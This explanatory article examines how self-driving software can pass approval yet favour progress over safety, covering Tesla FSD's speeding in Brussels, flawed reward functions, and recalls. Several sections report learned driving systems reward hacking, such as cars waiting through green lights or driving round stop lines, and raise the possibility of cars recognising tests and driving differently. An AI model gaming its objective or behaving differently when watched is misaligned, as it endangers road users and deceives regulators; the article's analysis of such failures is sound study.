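# Self-driving cars that pass approval but put efficiency before safety on the road

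## What it means for a car to pass its checks and still drive unsafely

A self-driving car has software that steers, accelerates and brakes for at least part of a journey. Before the public can use this software, a government authority must vouch for it in Europe, and the manufacturer must do so in the United States. Under either system, a car can meet every requirement and still take risks on the road to save time.

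Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a recent example. The Dutch vehicle authority RDW spent more than 18 months on it, with over 1,000 test runs on tracks and public roads. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the system met the applicable requirements, and RDW approved it in April 2026. In July johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, took the system out for three days and about 400 km. In the Brussels region, as johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) reports, the car broke the limit on 55% of the 30 km/h stretches in the test, and on those stretches it averaged 44 km/h. The group cites World Health Organization figures by which a car at 44 km/h is nearly six times as likely to kill a pedestrian it hits as a car at 30. Three days is a small sample, and an advocacy group collected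 it, but speeding on more than half the stretches is hard to put down to bad luck. The same testers found the car careful and courteous around people on foot and on bicycles. (Tesla has since renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving, as ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) notes; ETSC is the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety organisation in Brussels. Most writing about the system keeps the old name.)

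### Who is driving, and who vouches for the car

FSD (Supervised) is driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a human, who remains responsible, must supervise. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within set conditions, with no human supervising. The usual scale, from Level 0 to Level 5, comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering body SAE. Level 2 is driver assistance that handles steering and speed together. An ADS is any system at Level 3 or above. At Level 3, the human may stop watching but must take over when the system signals. At Level 4, the system can bring the car to a safe stop even if nobody takes over, which is why a robotaxi can run with no one at the wheel.

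The SAE levels describe the roles that designers intended for the human and the machine. They don't measure how well either performs. Under the SAE standard, a driver who ignores the road while using Level 1 cruise control is still the driver. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, summarizes the rule: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." So when a Level 2 car speeds, the person behind the wheel is responsible, even though software set the speed.

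Makers also design each system for certain roads, speeds, weather and times, called its operating conditions or "operational design domain". A Level 4 taxi service may cover only the streets of a few cities. Tesla instead offers FSD on nearly all roads, with a human supervising throughout.

RDW contrasts two ways of certifying that vehicles meet the rules. Under type approval, used in Europe, an authority tests a vehicle or system and certifies its compliance before sale. Under self-certification, used in the United States, the maker declares compliance and the regulator checks once the cars are in use.

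### From sensor data to steering

Engineers have traditionally split driving software into four parts, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes as a sequence. Suppose a cyclist is riding ahead on a narrow street. Perception identifies the cyclist from sensor data and estimates the cyclist's position and speed. Prediction forecasts where the cyclist will be over the next several seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed for the car, and control converts that plan into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

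The car's planning software chooses between waiting behind the cyclist and squeezing past. It compares the options against an objective, the quantity that its makers built or trained it to maximise. They may write the objective as a reward or, with the sign flipped, as a cost. One part of it usually rewards fast progress along the route. Other parts may reward smoothness or keeping traffic moving, and "efficiency" is a convenient word for all of these.

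Newer systems often replace the four parts with an end-to-end system, one large learned model that turns sensor data into driving actions without separately written rules. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), developers made this change because the parts fitted together badly. Engineers could tune perception to score well on detection measures that had little to do with good planning. The survey also criticises how loosely people now use the term "end-to-end". They apply it to very different designs, many of which keep recognisable internal structure and train it around the final driving behaviour.

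A car driven by a single learned model is harder to inspect than one built from separate parts. With separate parts, an engineer can look at what the perception system detected and how the planning system used it. A single learned model may contain no line of code that sets how many seconds of delay the car should accept to avoid a near miss. That tradeoff is spread across the model's learned parameters, so an inspector has to infer it from how the car drives.

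*Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) names imitation learning and reinforcement learning as the most prominent ways to train self-driving models. In imitation learning, the model learns to reproduce recorded driving, typically by humans. In reinforcement learning, it tries out actions, usually in simulation, and training strengthens the behavior that earns reward. Either method can produce a car that puts speed first, but for different reasons.

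### Five routes to the same behaviour

A driving system is misaligned when its objective favours something other than what its designers, regulators or the public want. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) trace this to a badly designed measure for scoring the software's driving. Improving the learning algorithm doesn't help, since even a perfect one is "only as good as the performance metric it is optimizing." They also point out that passengers, manufacturers, taxi companies, regulators, pedestrians and residents all have a stake in that measure. A passenger late for a train and a parent living on the street will rank the same drive differently, so it helps to ask whose wishes a system is misaligned with.

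The most direct cause is an objective that gives progress too much weight. Knox and colleagues list what a complete driving objective might have to cover, including progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. Designers have to combine all of these into a single number. If they make the penalty for breaking the law too small, an illegal drive will score best whenever it saves enough time, and if they leave the law out altogether, breaking it carries no penalty.

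Knox and colleagues took nine published reward functions and compared two imaginary drives under each. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other, it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine functions scored the crash higher, though presumably everyone would prefer the parked car. The functions came from research papers, one of them about a racing video game, so the result doesn't show how cars on sale are programmed. It does suggest that experts easily get the weights in a reward function wrong, and that they can do so without noticing.

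A car can also learn unsafe habits by copying human drivers, even if none of its weights are faulty. Imitation learning penalises a model for departing from its recordings. If the drivers in those recordings did 40 in a 30 zone, training treats 40 as correct and penalises a model that keeps to 30. Tesla's defence of its speeds is compatible with this explanation. The company published a study in September 2026 saying that cars with FSD do not speed excessively and match the speed of the traffic around them, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). But someone watching the cars could not distinguish copied habits from a deliberate decision to keep up with traffic.

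A third way an unsafe car can pass is that the tests leave out situations it handles badly. For example, a system may overtake too readily, but testers won't find out if no test run includes someone it shouldn't overtake. Belgian law forbids cars to pass cyclists on cycle streets, yet johanna.be recorded FSD repeatedly trying to do so. Outsiders can't easily find out whether the Dutch test runs included anything like a Belgian cycle street, because RDW treats some of what manufacturers submit as commercially sensitive and does not always disclose the substance.

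Test recognition, the fourth, means that the car behaves differently because the situation looks like a test. The tests may then mislead even if they cover the right situations. The cue could be a closed track, a dummy pedestrian or a standard sequence of speeds. An engineer might program the response on purpose or, at least in principle, a learned model might pick up the cue in training without anyone intending it. The Brussels results contain no sign of this, though three days on public streets could hardly have detected it.

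Finally, the rules may openly permit a car to trade safety for efficiency. Afonso's *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026) reports that FSD's European approval let the system exceed speed limits by a set margin, which RDW cut from 50% to 10% in November 2026 at Tesla's request. ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) argues that the law does not allow any such margin. If RDW has read the law correctly, a car using the margin is behaving as its designers and regulator accepted, and any misalignment is with the people who live along the road.

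These causes can combine. The software may favor speed because its design gives heavy weight to progress or because it copied the habit from human drivers. It can then pass the tests because they have gaps or because it detects that it is being tested and drives more safely. If the rules allow cars to trade safety for efficiency, more testing would not prevent the problem, since the car already complies.

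### Misaligned, or just bad at driving

Misalignment is different from incompetence. An incompetent system fails at what its objective requires, such as detecting a pedestrian or judging the distance correctly. A misaligned system does both but passes too close anyway, because its objective scores that higher than waiting. One test is whether the car would still do the same thing with perfect information, in which case better cameras won't fix the problem.

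A self-driving system can have both poor perception and a preference for efficiency over safety. *Reuters: Tesla used misleading safety data to win FSD approval in Europe* (newmobility.news, 2026) reports that Dutch testing had found FSD unreliable at detecting motorcyclists, which is a failure of perception. It also reports that Swedish investigators were surprised to find FSD routinely exceeding posted speed limits, which might reflect a preference for efficiency.

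It is often very hard to tell from outside whether a car drives unsafely because it is incompetent or because it puts efficiency before safety. *We took a self-driving car on the road for 100 days* (Zheng, 2026) describes more than 500 safety-critical events that a University of Queensland team recorded while driving a Tesla with FSD every day. RDW warns that American and European versions of FSD are not comparable, and some of the same caution presumably applies to the Australian one. Most of the events were everyday situations. On one small bridge the car weaved from side to side almost every time. This gained it nothing, so it was surely incompetence. In school zones the team had to intervene more than 90% of the time. Failing to slow down outside a school looks like a preference for speed, but the car once obeyed the school limit in the evening, long after the children had gone home.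 That mistake is consistent with trouble reading the times on the sign, not with a preference for speed. At one merge, neither the Tesla nor the other car gave way until Zheng stepped in. The software may have failed to predict what the other driver would do, or it may have predicted correctly and given too little weight to yielding.

A car's mistakes suggest incompetence if they sometimes save time and sometimes lose it, but a preference for speed if they nearly always save time. This is only a rough guide, because software that misses a low speed limit and falls back on a higher default will also err in one direction, even if it has no preference for speed.

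In many of the 30 km/h zones in Brussels, johanna.be found, the car read the sign correctly but then displayed a limit of 50 to the driver. The group thinks this error contributed to the speeding, and 44 km/h is under 50. But it is also just under 45, the most that a 50% margin would allow in a 30 zone, and that margin was still in force in July. It may also be roughly the speed local drivers do on those streets. The car could therefore have been following the wrong limit, using the permitted margin or imitating other drivers. Someone with Tesla's internal logs could probably tell which limit the planner was using, but an outside observer with a stopwatch and a camera can't. The Flemish transport ministry, which approved FSD in Belgium, didn't try to settle the question. Its spokesman told Reuters, in a report carried by Claims Journal, that the driver "remains 100% responsible" if the system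 errs or fails to apply a traffic rule correctly.

Gains in efficiency don't always reduce safety, and too much caution can cause problems too. Knox and colleagues found some of these problems in the reward functions they reviewed. One penalised changing lanes, even though moving over is the safe response to a pedestrian behaving erratically at the kerb. A car may also fail to accelerate out of the path of a collision if its objective penalises acceleration too heavily. A very large penalty for crashing can teach a half-trained system that the best policy is never to move. In ordinary traffic, a car that brakes hard for shadows risks being hit from behind, whereas smooth braking improves comfort, traffic flow and safety.

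The net result of these effects on real roads is difficult to measure. Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, named after the EU provision for approving new technology, compares driving with FSD to manual driving. The company concedes there that its fleet-wide studies do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or how complicated the driving was. Drivers may simply be switching FSD on where the driving is easy.

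## How driving software weighs progress against the risk of a crash

To choose between waiting behind a cyclist and squeezing past, planning software typically scores several candidate paths for the next few seconds, and the car follows the best one. The score is often a weighted sum. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the terms that researchers put into it under four headings:

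score = (w₁ × safety) + (w₂ × progress) + (w₃ × comfort) + (w₄ × traffic rules)

The progress term may reward speed or the distance covered along the route. The safety term may subtract points for a predicted collision or for a short time to collision (the seconds left before two road users hit each other if neither changes course). Comfort terms usually penalise hard acceleration and jerk (sudden changes in acceleration), and rule terms penalise violations such as speeding or leaving the lane. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists many variants, including a reward for keeping a safe time gap to the car in front. The weights w₁ to w₄ determine how much progress is needed to offset a given amount of danger.

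Knox and colleagues reproduce the reward function of LeTS-Drive, a 2019 research system for driving through crowds. The car loses 0.1 points for every tenth of a second of its trip, and 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points if it hits a pedestrian, where v is its speed in metres per second. Suppose it could save 20 seconds by squeezing past a pedestrian at 5 metres per second (18 km/h). It would save 20 points by passing but lose 25,500 in a collision, so passing scores higher than waiting whenever the chance of a collision is below about 1 in 1,275.

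In reinforcement learning, the same kind of sum serves as the reward. A conventional planner computes the sum in the car, for each candidate path, many times a second. In reinforcement learning, the training program computes it after every simulated step, often a tenth of a second long, and adds up the results over the whole drive. It then adjusts the model to raise the average total. The finished car may retain the behavior that the formula rewarded without containing the formula itself. Abouelazm and colleagues say their criticisms of rewards also apply to the objectives of conventional planners.

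### What a crash has to cost

Suppose that a completed 10 km trip scores 10 points, staying parked scores zero and a crash scores −100. If p is the chance of crashing on a trip, the average score for setting out is 10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p, which equals zero when p is 1 in 11. At this "indifference point" the car crashes on average once per 110 km, and a car that crashes less often scores higher by driving than by staying parked. Even though the penalty for a crash is ten times the reward for a trip, a car that crashed once every six working days on a commute of 10 km each way would still score higher by driving.

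Suppose the public will accept only one crash per 800,000 km, or one in 80,000 trips. For driving and parking to score the same at that rate, the penalty for a crash must cancel the points from the other 79,999 trips, so it must be about 800,000 points. In general, if each kilometre earns one point, the penalty must roughly equal the number of kilometres the public wants between crashes.

The size of the crash penalty relative to the reward for progress governs the small decisions a robotaxi makes on the road. With a penalty of 100 points, a manoeuvre that gains one point is worthwhile only if the risk of a crash is below about 1 in 100, and with a penalty of 800,000, the risk has to be below about 1 in 800,000.

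A crash penalty of 800,000 points is hard to train with because a car this safe almost never crashes, so the penalty almost never appears in the training data. At an average of 30 km/h, the car would drive non-stop for about three years between crashes. Nearly 99 out of 100 training batches of 1,000 trips would contain no crash, and in those batches driving a little faster or closer appears to carry no penalty. When a crash does occur, its penalty far outweighs all the other scores in the batch. Scores would vary from trip to trip with a standard deviation of about 2,800 points, while a successful trip is worth only 10, and the training algorithm would have to work out which of thousands of earlier decisions caused the crash.

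Simulation helps because it can cover long distances quickly. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a training system called GigaFlow accumulates 1.6 billion km of simulated driving in ten days. At one crash per 800,000 km, that would include 2,000 crashes. This is probably enough to learn something from, if simulated cars crash for the same reasons as real ones.

Early in training, the car crashes often, so it can learn never to move if the penalty for crashing is huge. *DriveMind* (2025) describes two training set-ups whose rewards gave nothing for making progress. In one, the best strategy was often to stay still, and in the other, the car settled at speeds near zero. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. Developers could also begin training with a model that already drives reasonably well.

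Most training also discounts future rewards and penalties, so a penalty counts for less the later it arrives. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) uses a common setting that takes 1% off for each tenth of a second of delay, so a penalty ten seconds away counts for only 37% of its value. A car that tailgates is rewarded for its progress immediately, while the crash, if there is one, comes later.

Developers can make up for the shortage of crashes by penalising near misses, which are far more common. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a crash penalty with a continuous penalty for risky situations, such as one that grows as the time to collision shrinks. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports that its simulated car learned to drive safely even with the crash penalty set to zero, because it learned to anticipate danger from a separate reward at every step. Developers can therefore teach caution without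 a huge crash penalty, though crashing still had a downside in that experiment because the car earned no reward after a collision.

Developers who use imitation learning don't have to choose a penalty for crashes, but they face the same shortage of examples. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes how a model trained on recordings of driving failed to respond properly when the car ahead slowed to a stop. The recordings contained too few of the moments before such a stop, so the model never learned to brake and steer around the other car.

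### How much risk published rewards accept

The indifference test for driving rewards comes from Knox and colleagues, who reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and studied ten in detail. Nine of the ten gave enough information to estimate scores, and in seven of those nine, the reward function scores a drive that ends in a crash above staying parked. These seven have no indifference point, because driving scores higher than parking however often the car crashes.

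Knox and colleagues compared the crash risk that reward functions for self-driving cars allow with human crash rates. They took police-reported crashes per kilometre for American drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group that crashes most, and multiplied the risk by 37 to represent a drunk teenager. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that. The strictest, LeTS-Drive, allowed a 1 in 1,275 chance of hitting a pedestrian, and would still allow a car to crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. The comparison is rough because, for example, police reports miss many minor bumps that a simulator can count, but a great many bumps would have to go unreported to explain a 2,000-fold difference.

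The leniency comes from how the individual reward functions weigh crashes against progress. One, for crossing intersections, gives 1 point for getting across and deducts 10 for a collision, the same ratio as in the 10 km example. Another, for motorway driving, gives half a point for each car overtaken and deducts 10 for a crash, so 20 overtakes offset one crash. The oddest is the reward function published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and multiplies collision damage by 0.00002. Knox and colleagues describe damage as running from 0 to 1. If so, the direct penalty for the worst possible crash equals the reward for moving forward by a fiftieth of a millimetre. The car also loses the reward it would have received on the rest of the trip, and in practice it learns to avoid crashes mostly because of that loss.

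All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a car, watched it drive and adjusted the terms or weights until the driving looked satisfactory. This process never requires anyone to decide how many crashes are acceptable. It can also produce weights that suit one simulated town and one length of training, with unknown effects elsewhere.

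Trial-and-error design is one of eight warning signs for which Knox and colleagues propose checks. Four of them show that a reward is definitely flawed:

- it contains hints about how to drive, without any guarantee that the hints do no harm;
- it ranks two drives differently from the way people would;
- its indifference point implies too much risk;
- it has loopholes that a car can learn to exploit.

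The other four are reasons to look more closely. They are trial and error, leaving out something that matters, counting the same thing twice, and not fully describing the training problem.

Lenient penalties can be defended as a training aid, because if a large penalty makes the car freeze, a small one at least gets it moving, and nobody intends to put the result on the road. Knox and colleagues accept that freezing is a real problem, but they object to solving it by changing the goal. How strongly a penalty discourages driving depends on how well the car drives at the time, so a penalty that suits a beginner will be too small for an expert.

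More recent rewards have similar proportions. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, train cars on a map of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope eventually to deploy the software. Each waypoint along the route earns 0.25 points. At the strictest setting, a car that collides at 36 km/h loses 2 points, which is what it earns for passing eight waypoints, or about 40 seconds of driving at the speed limit. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Those figures may be only part of the objective, because safe reinforcement learning often handles risk separately from the reward.

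Knox and colleagues suggest measuring everything in money instead of tuning weights by eye. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a passenger's time is worth, say, $20 an hour, then saving 20 seconds is worth 11 cents, which would justify about a 1 in 100 million risk of killing someone. Even if only one in a hundred collisions at 18 km/h were fatal, the acceptable chance of a collision would be about 1 in a million. Counting injuries would lower it further, but LeTS-Drive accepts a chance of 1 in 1,275.

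### When a hint becomes the goal

Most feedback on a real drive comes at the end, when the car has either arrived or not. To speed up learning, researchers add smaller rewards for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, a practice called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed did this. Some rewarded the car for overtaking or for keeping its distance from other vehicles, and others penalised it for straying from the middle of the lane.

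Training can maximise a hint at the expense of whatever the hint stood for. For example, the penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Some forms of shaping come with a mathematical guarantee, for example that the hints don't change which way of driving is best. ("Safe" shaping refers to this kind of guarantee, not to preventing injuries.) Knox and colleagues looked closely at eight of the 13 publications and found that none discussed such a guarantee or separated its hints from its real goal. A car-racing study did report that its cars failed to take the fastest line because the reward kept them in the centre of the track.

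Abouelazm and colleagues say that reward terms for progress are especially prone to conflict with safety, because a car has to move to make progress and moving carries risk. Many rewards use speed as a stand-in for progress. Others set a target speed and penalise any departure from it. The target is often fixed, typically at the speed limit, whatever the traffic or weather, so a car that slows down in fog loses points. None of the publications they reviewed treated the speed limit as strictly binding. The penalty grew with the excess speed, so a car slightly over the limit received only a small penalty.

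The conflict between progress and safety is clearest when the road is blocked. Abouelazm and colleagues, following Knox and colleagues, point out that a car facing a fixed obstacle may score better by driving into it than by waiting, because the penalty for lost time keeps growing. In one of the reward functions that Knox and colleagues list, a car loses 1 point for each second it is stationary and 10 points for a crash. After ten seconds of waiting, it has lost as many points as it would in a crash, and a crash would also end the time penalty.

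Reward shaping can also make a car too slow. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained a car with the reward from Roach, a popular planner for the CARLA simulator. The car earns reward at every step for driving at the right speed, which is zero at a red light. Lights in the simulator stay red for a long time and green only briefly. The car sometimes learned to wait through the green for the next red, when it could again earn reward by standing still. In many training runs the car eventually stopped doing this, but it still slowed down as it approached a green light, presumably because it would earn that easy reward if the light turned red.

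This is reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers didn't want. Jaeger and colleagues fixed it by rewarding only the share of the route completed. A whole route is worth 100 points, so the car can't keep collecting points by waiting. Speeding and other lesser offences reduce the points earned while they last, and a collision ends the drive. When the researchers made the training batches four times larger, a car trained on the Roach reward fell from 34 to 2 on a driving score out of 100, while one trained on the new reward rose from 21 to 38. With 300 million samples of experience, the car trained on the new reward reached 64.

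Even this cleaner reward fails Knox and colleagues' comparison. Jaeger and colleagues kept the extra penalty for a collision at 1 point to avoid discouraging the car from setting off. A car that drives half the route and then crashes would earn about 49 points, while a parked car would earn none. Completing the route without a crash earns 100, so the reward still favors avoiding crashes where possible. But no crash rate is high enough for the reward to favor staying parked.

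### What recent training runs did to safety

Several experiments from 2026 measured what happens to safety when training pushes for progress. In *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) started with a rather hesitant model that had learned from human driving, then trained it by reinforcement learning on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded traffic scenes. The reward was the benchmark's overall score. A collision or leaving the road can reduce that score to zero, and progress has a weight of 5/12 among the remaining measures. Progress rose from 81.7 to 88.8 out of 100, but the car collided and left the road more often. The overall score fell from 87.8 to 85.7, even though training was meant to raise it.

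Ye and colleagues explain that progress was the easiest part of the score to improve, so the model learned to make progress first. By the time training began to correct unsafe driving, there were only aggressive ways of driving to select from. Even a reward that severely penalizes crashes can therefore produce aggressive driving, at least for a while, if speed is easier to learn than caution.

The remedy was a second stage of training that gave no reward for an unsafe path and otherwise rewarded safety and ending up close to where the human driver had. The overall score rose to 91.8, with progress still at 88.9. The car scored 98.6 on avoiding at-fault collisions, up from 94.8 after the first stage but below the 99.1 reached by training on the safety reward alone. The recorded human drivers scored 100 on collisions and 87.5 on progress, so the final model moved along the route slightly faster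 than they did but crashed more.

Another experiment in the same paper shows how researchers can favor progress when they choose which version to keep. Adding time to collision to the second-stage reward slightly improved the collision and time-to-collision scores, but progress fell to 86.9 and the overall score to 91.2. The researchers judged this version too conservative and preferred the slightly less safe one. They were following the benchmark, and a company with a similar scorecard might well do the same.

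In *GWMDriveVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked at qualities that the reward left out. Some of these researchers work at the Chinese carmaker Great Wall Motor, but the models were built for research and were not the software in its cars. Reinforcement learning raised the rewarded score, largely through better progress and fewer departures from the road. But "extended comfort", which measures whether a car's successive plans agree with one another, fell sharply in three of the four models they compared. Two dropped from above 85 to 27.5 and 21.5, and a third from 63.7 to 19.7. The reward had no term for extended comfort, so nothing in training kept it from falling.

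They also took a model that had learned to cope with blurred and darkened camera images and trained it further on clear images with the standard reward. Blurred images then lowered its driving score more than before. The losses came from collisions and shorter times to collision, and a gain in progress partly offset them. The effect was small, less than one point out of 100, but this kind of change is worrying because a car that sees badly ought to slow down.

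The clearest recent case of reward hacking on the safety side comes from Tartu. Sisask and colleagues penalised their cars for crossing a stop line on red, but each line covered only the lane that led into the junction. Some cars moved into the oncoming lane, drove round the end of the line and went through on red with no penalty. Sisask and colleagues watched 110 red-light violations in the CARLA simulator and attributed about 16% to this manoeuvre. Most of the others came from a mismatch between two definitions of running a red light. The researchers propose an additional penalty for driving through the junction itself on red, but they haven't tested it.

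The same cars had no incentive to stop at stop signs, because the map didn't distinguish them from yield signs. In most of the 117 recorded violations, the car had no other vehicle to give way to or stopped in the wrong place. In 14% of the violations, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. At crosswalks, it stopped for 39% of the pedestrians waiting to cross, although the reward didn't cover how it treated pedestrians.

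This experiment also gives direct evidence that the weights affect how the cars drive. Each simulated car received a random collision penalty coefficient between 0 and 1. In 49% of collisions, at least one of the cars had a coefficient below 0.1, compared with the roughly 19% expected if the penalty had made no difference. Cars with a very low penalty for leaving the road did so more often, but raising that coefficient above 0.25 brought no further improvement.

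GigaFlow, which inspired this set-up, also trains one model across a range of weights. The weights are an input, so in principle an operator could make the finished car more or less pushy by changing a few numbers, without retraining the model. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* notes that the designer's work then moves from shaping the reward to choosing the range of weights.

Other researchers have tried to close loopholes in scoring before a model learns to exploit them. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a score based on human ratings of planned paths. The standard version checks the car's planned position only at three and five seconds, so the path could wander in between without affecting the score. It also compares the plan with each rated path and keeps only the highest score, so a model could learn to always aim for the easiest path. For training,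 the researchers checked the position every second and averaged over the rated paths, with weights that the model couldn't influence.

Some adjustments achieve little. *CARE-Drive* (2026) tested a "safety-gated" progress reward, and the overall score rose only from 88.74 to 88.84. Doubling the new term's weight erased the gain. Leaving out progress altogether also has drawbacks. In *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025), a model trained only on safety rewards scored 72.0, and adding a progress reward raised this to 82.4. Some of that gain is automatic because the benchmark score includes progress, but a car does have to make progress to be useful.

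Some behaviour is hard to write down as a reward in the first place. Sisask and colleagues admit that they have no general way to compute whether a car gave way properly, and they suggest learning such things from human drivers. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) tried this in simulation. For cars trained on 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving cut at-fault collisions from 28.9% to 16.8%. Three hours of it helped less, with 21.8%. Cars that trained on 10,000 maps without any human data did far better than either, at 3.2%, so variety of experience counted for more than human example. (Researchers have also proposed ranking the rules or making safety a hard constraint, so that no amount of progress can buy a violation.)

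### What outsiders can learn about cars on sale

None of these papers gives the objective or the weights used in a commercial product, whether an ADS or driver assistance. They do show that the problem is common in research and that people in industry know about it, since four of the Knox study's five authors worked at Bosch, a major supplier to carmakers. A maker might use a far larger crash penalty than these researchers did, or add separate safety rules on top of the learned model, and either would change how its cars trade progress against the risk of a crash.

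Published descriptions often lack the detail to settle such questions, even for academic systems. Only one of the ten publications that Knox and colleagues studied closely thoroughly described its reward and training set-up, and they had to get the missing details from the authors. A regulator would learn very little from a list of reward terms without their weights. Zhu and Zhao (2021), in *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning*, found that designers make these choices largely by experiment, and that changing the design or tuning the parameters can produce substantially different driving.

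Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out the weights from how the car drives, by searching for a reward under which the observed driving would be the best choice. But as Zhu and Zhao note, several different rewards may explain the same driving. For example, one car averaged 44 km/h in Brussels, and either a high weight on progress or a permitted margin above the speed limit would produce that speed.

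The maker is in a better position to assess how the software trades progress against crash risk, because it can run the same situation repeatedly. With a conventional planner, it can read the weights assigned to each. An end-to-end system trained mainly on human driving may have no such weights, but the maker could still measure the tradeoff from the car's behaviour. It could simulate the same overtaking manoeuvre hundreds of times, gradually narrowing the gap, and record the collision risk at which the car stops pulling out.

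## Cases where efficiency was put first on public roads

Carmakers rarely publish the objectives of their software, but recalls and crash investigations sometimes show how a car's software balanced time or smoothness against risk. A maker that recalls cars in the United States must describe the defect and its cause to the regulator. After a serious crash, investigators may obtain the car's logs.

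### Tesla's rolling stops

On 20 October 2020, Tesla sent a software update to a limited group of drivers who were trying out FSD Beta, the forerunner of FSD (Supervised) and, like it, driver assistance. The update let their cars roll through all-way stops, which are junctions where every approach has a stop sign and every driver must halt. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a car could do this only if:

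- the driver had enabled the feature in the settings;
- the car was approaching an all-way stop;
- it was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h);
- it detected no relevant moving cars near the junction;
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there;
- it had a clear enough view on the approach;
- every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph (48 km/h) or less.

If any of these failed, the car came to a complete stop.

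The conditions rule out a misread sign as the explanation. The software had to identify the junction as an all-way stop before it could roll through, and Tesla's engineers had specified when it should. The recall report gives no reason for the feature, and Hill (2022), a motoring journalist, found it puzzling because the law requires a complete stop. The obvious candidate is saving time, though braking from 5.6 mph to a halt and pulling away again adds only one or two seconds, plus however long the car stands at the line. A rolling stop is also smoother, and many human drivers do it, so a car that halts fully at an empty junction may annoy its owner and the driver behind.

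Two of the conditions depend on the car not having detected anyone. If it failed to notice a cyclist, it met the condition about cyclists and could roll on. A full stop gives time for a second look, which is most useful when a driver or a camera has missed somebody at first. The low speed would have limited any harm, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

No authority had to approve the feature before release, because manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles, and the recall report lists no federal safety standard that the feature violated. The feature had been on the road for almost 15 months when Tesla met the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, on 10 and 19 January 2022. On 20 January, Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars. Tesla's notice for owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop”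 Functionality*, describes the company as having acted "proactively", but the two meetings with the regulator probably contributed to the decision. A software update switched the feature off.

In February 2023, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with FSD Beta under pressure from NHTSA (Fortune, 2023). The complaints included cars failing to stop completely, driving straight on from a turn-only lane, and not always following speed limits. Tesla had already disabled the feature it wrote to allow incomplete stops, so these later ones presumably had another cause.

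### From Sloth to Mad Max

Since October 2025, American drivers using FSD have been able to choose among five "speed profiles", described in the *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* chapter of Tesla's owner's manual. Sloth stays under the speed limit. Chill keeps to slower lanes and rarely changes lane, and Standard matches the flow of traffic. Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often, and Mad Max is faster still. Sloth arrived with version 14.1 and Mad Max shortly afterwards with version 14.1.2, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026).

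The profiles change the car's maximum speed as well as how it behaves in traffic. According to Tesla's release notes, reproduced in *Version 2026.4.5* by the app company Tessie, "The more assertive the profile, the higher the max speed." Drivers previously used a scroll wheel to set how far above the limit the car could go. The wheel now selects a profile instead, a change that Larry's World's *Tesla's FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed* criticizes. A driver who picks the Hurry profile accepts the maximum Tesla has set for it, although under the release notes the driver is still responsible for the car's speed at all times.

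Tesla's AI chief said that Mad Max mode was for "when you’re late to your flight, or to pick your kid from school", according to the technology site Notebookcheck, which added that the mode would do nothing illegal. Within days, drivers were reporting that cars with FSD went at least 15 mph (24 km/h) over the limit and failed to stop at stop signs, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation*. Jalopnik concludes that since Tesla's cameras can read the signs, the software must be choosing to break the law. This is a fair conclusion about speeding, since the release notes tie a higher maximum speed to a more assertive profile, and a later Reuters report in Claims Journal confirms that FSD can exceed posted limits in the United States. But it goes too far for stop signs, because a camera that can read a sign will still miss some.

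On a road with a 65 mph limit, driving at 80 saves about 1 minute 44 seconds every 10 miles, but it raises the energy the car carries into a crash by about half. On a street with a 30 mph limit, driving at 45 more than doubles that energy.

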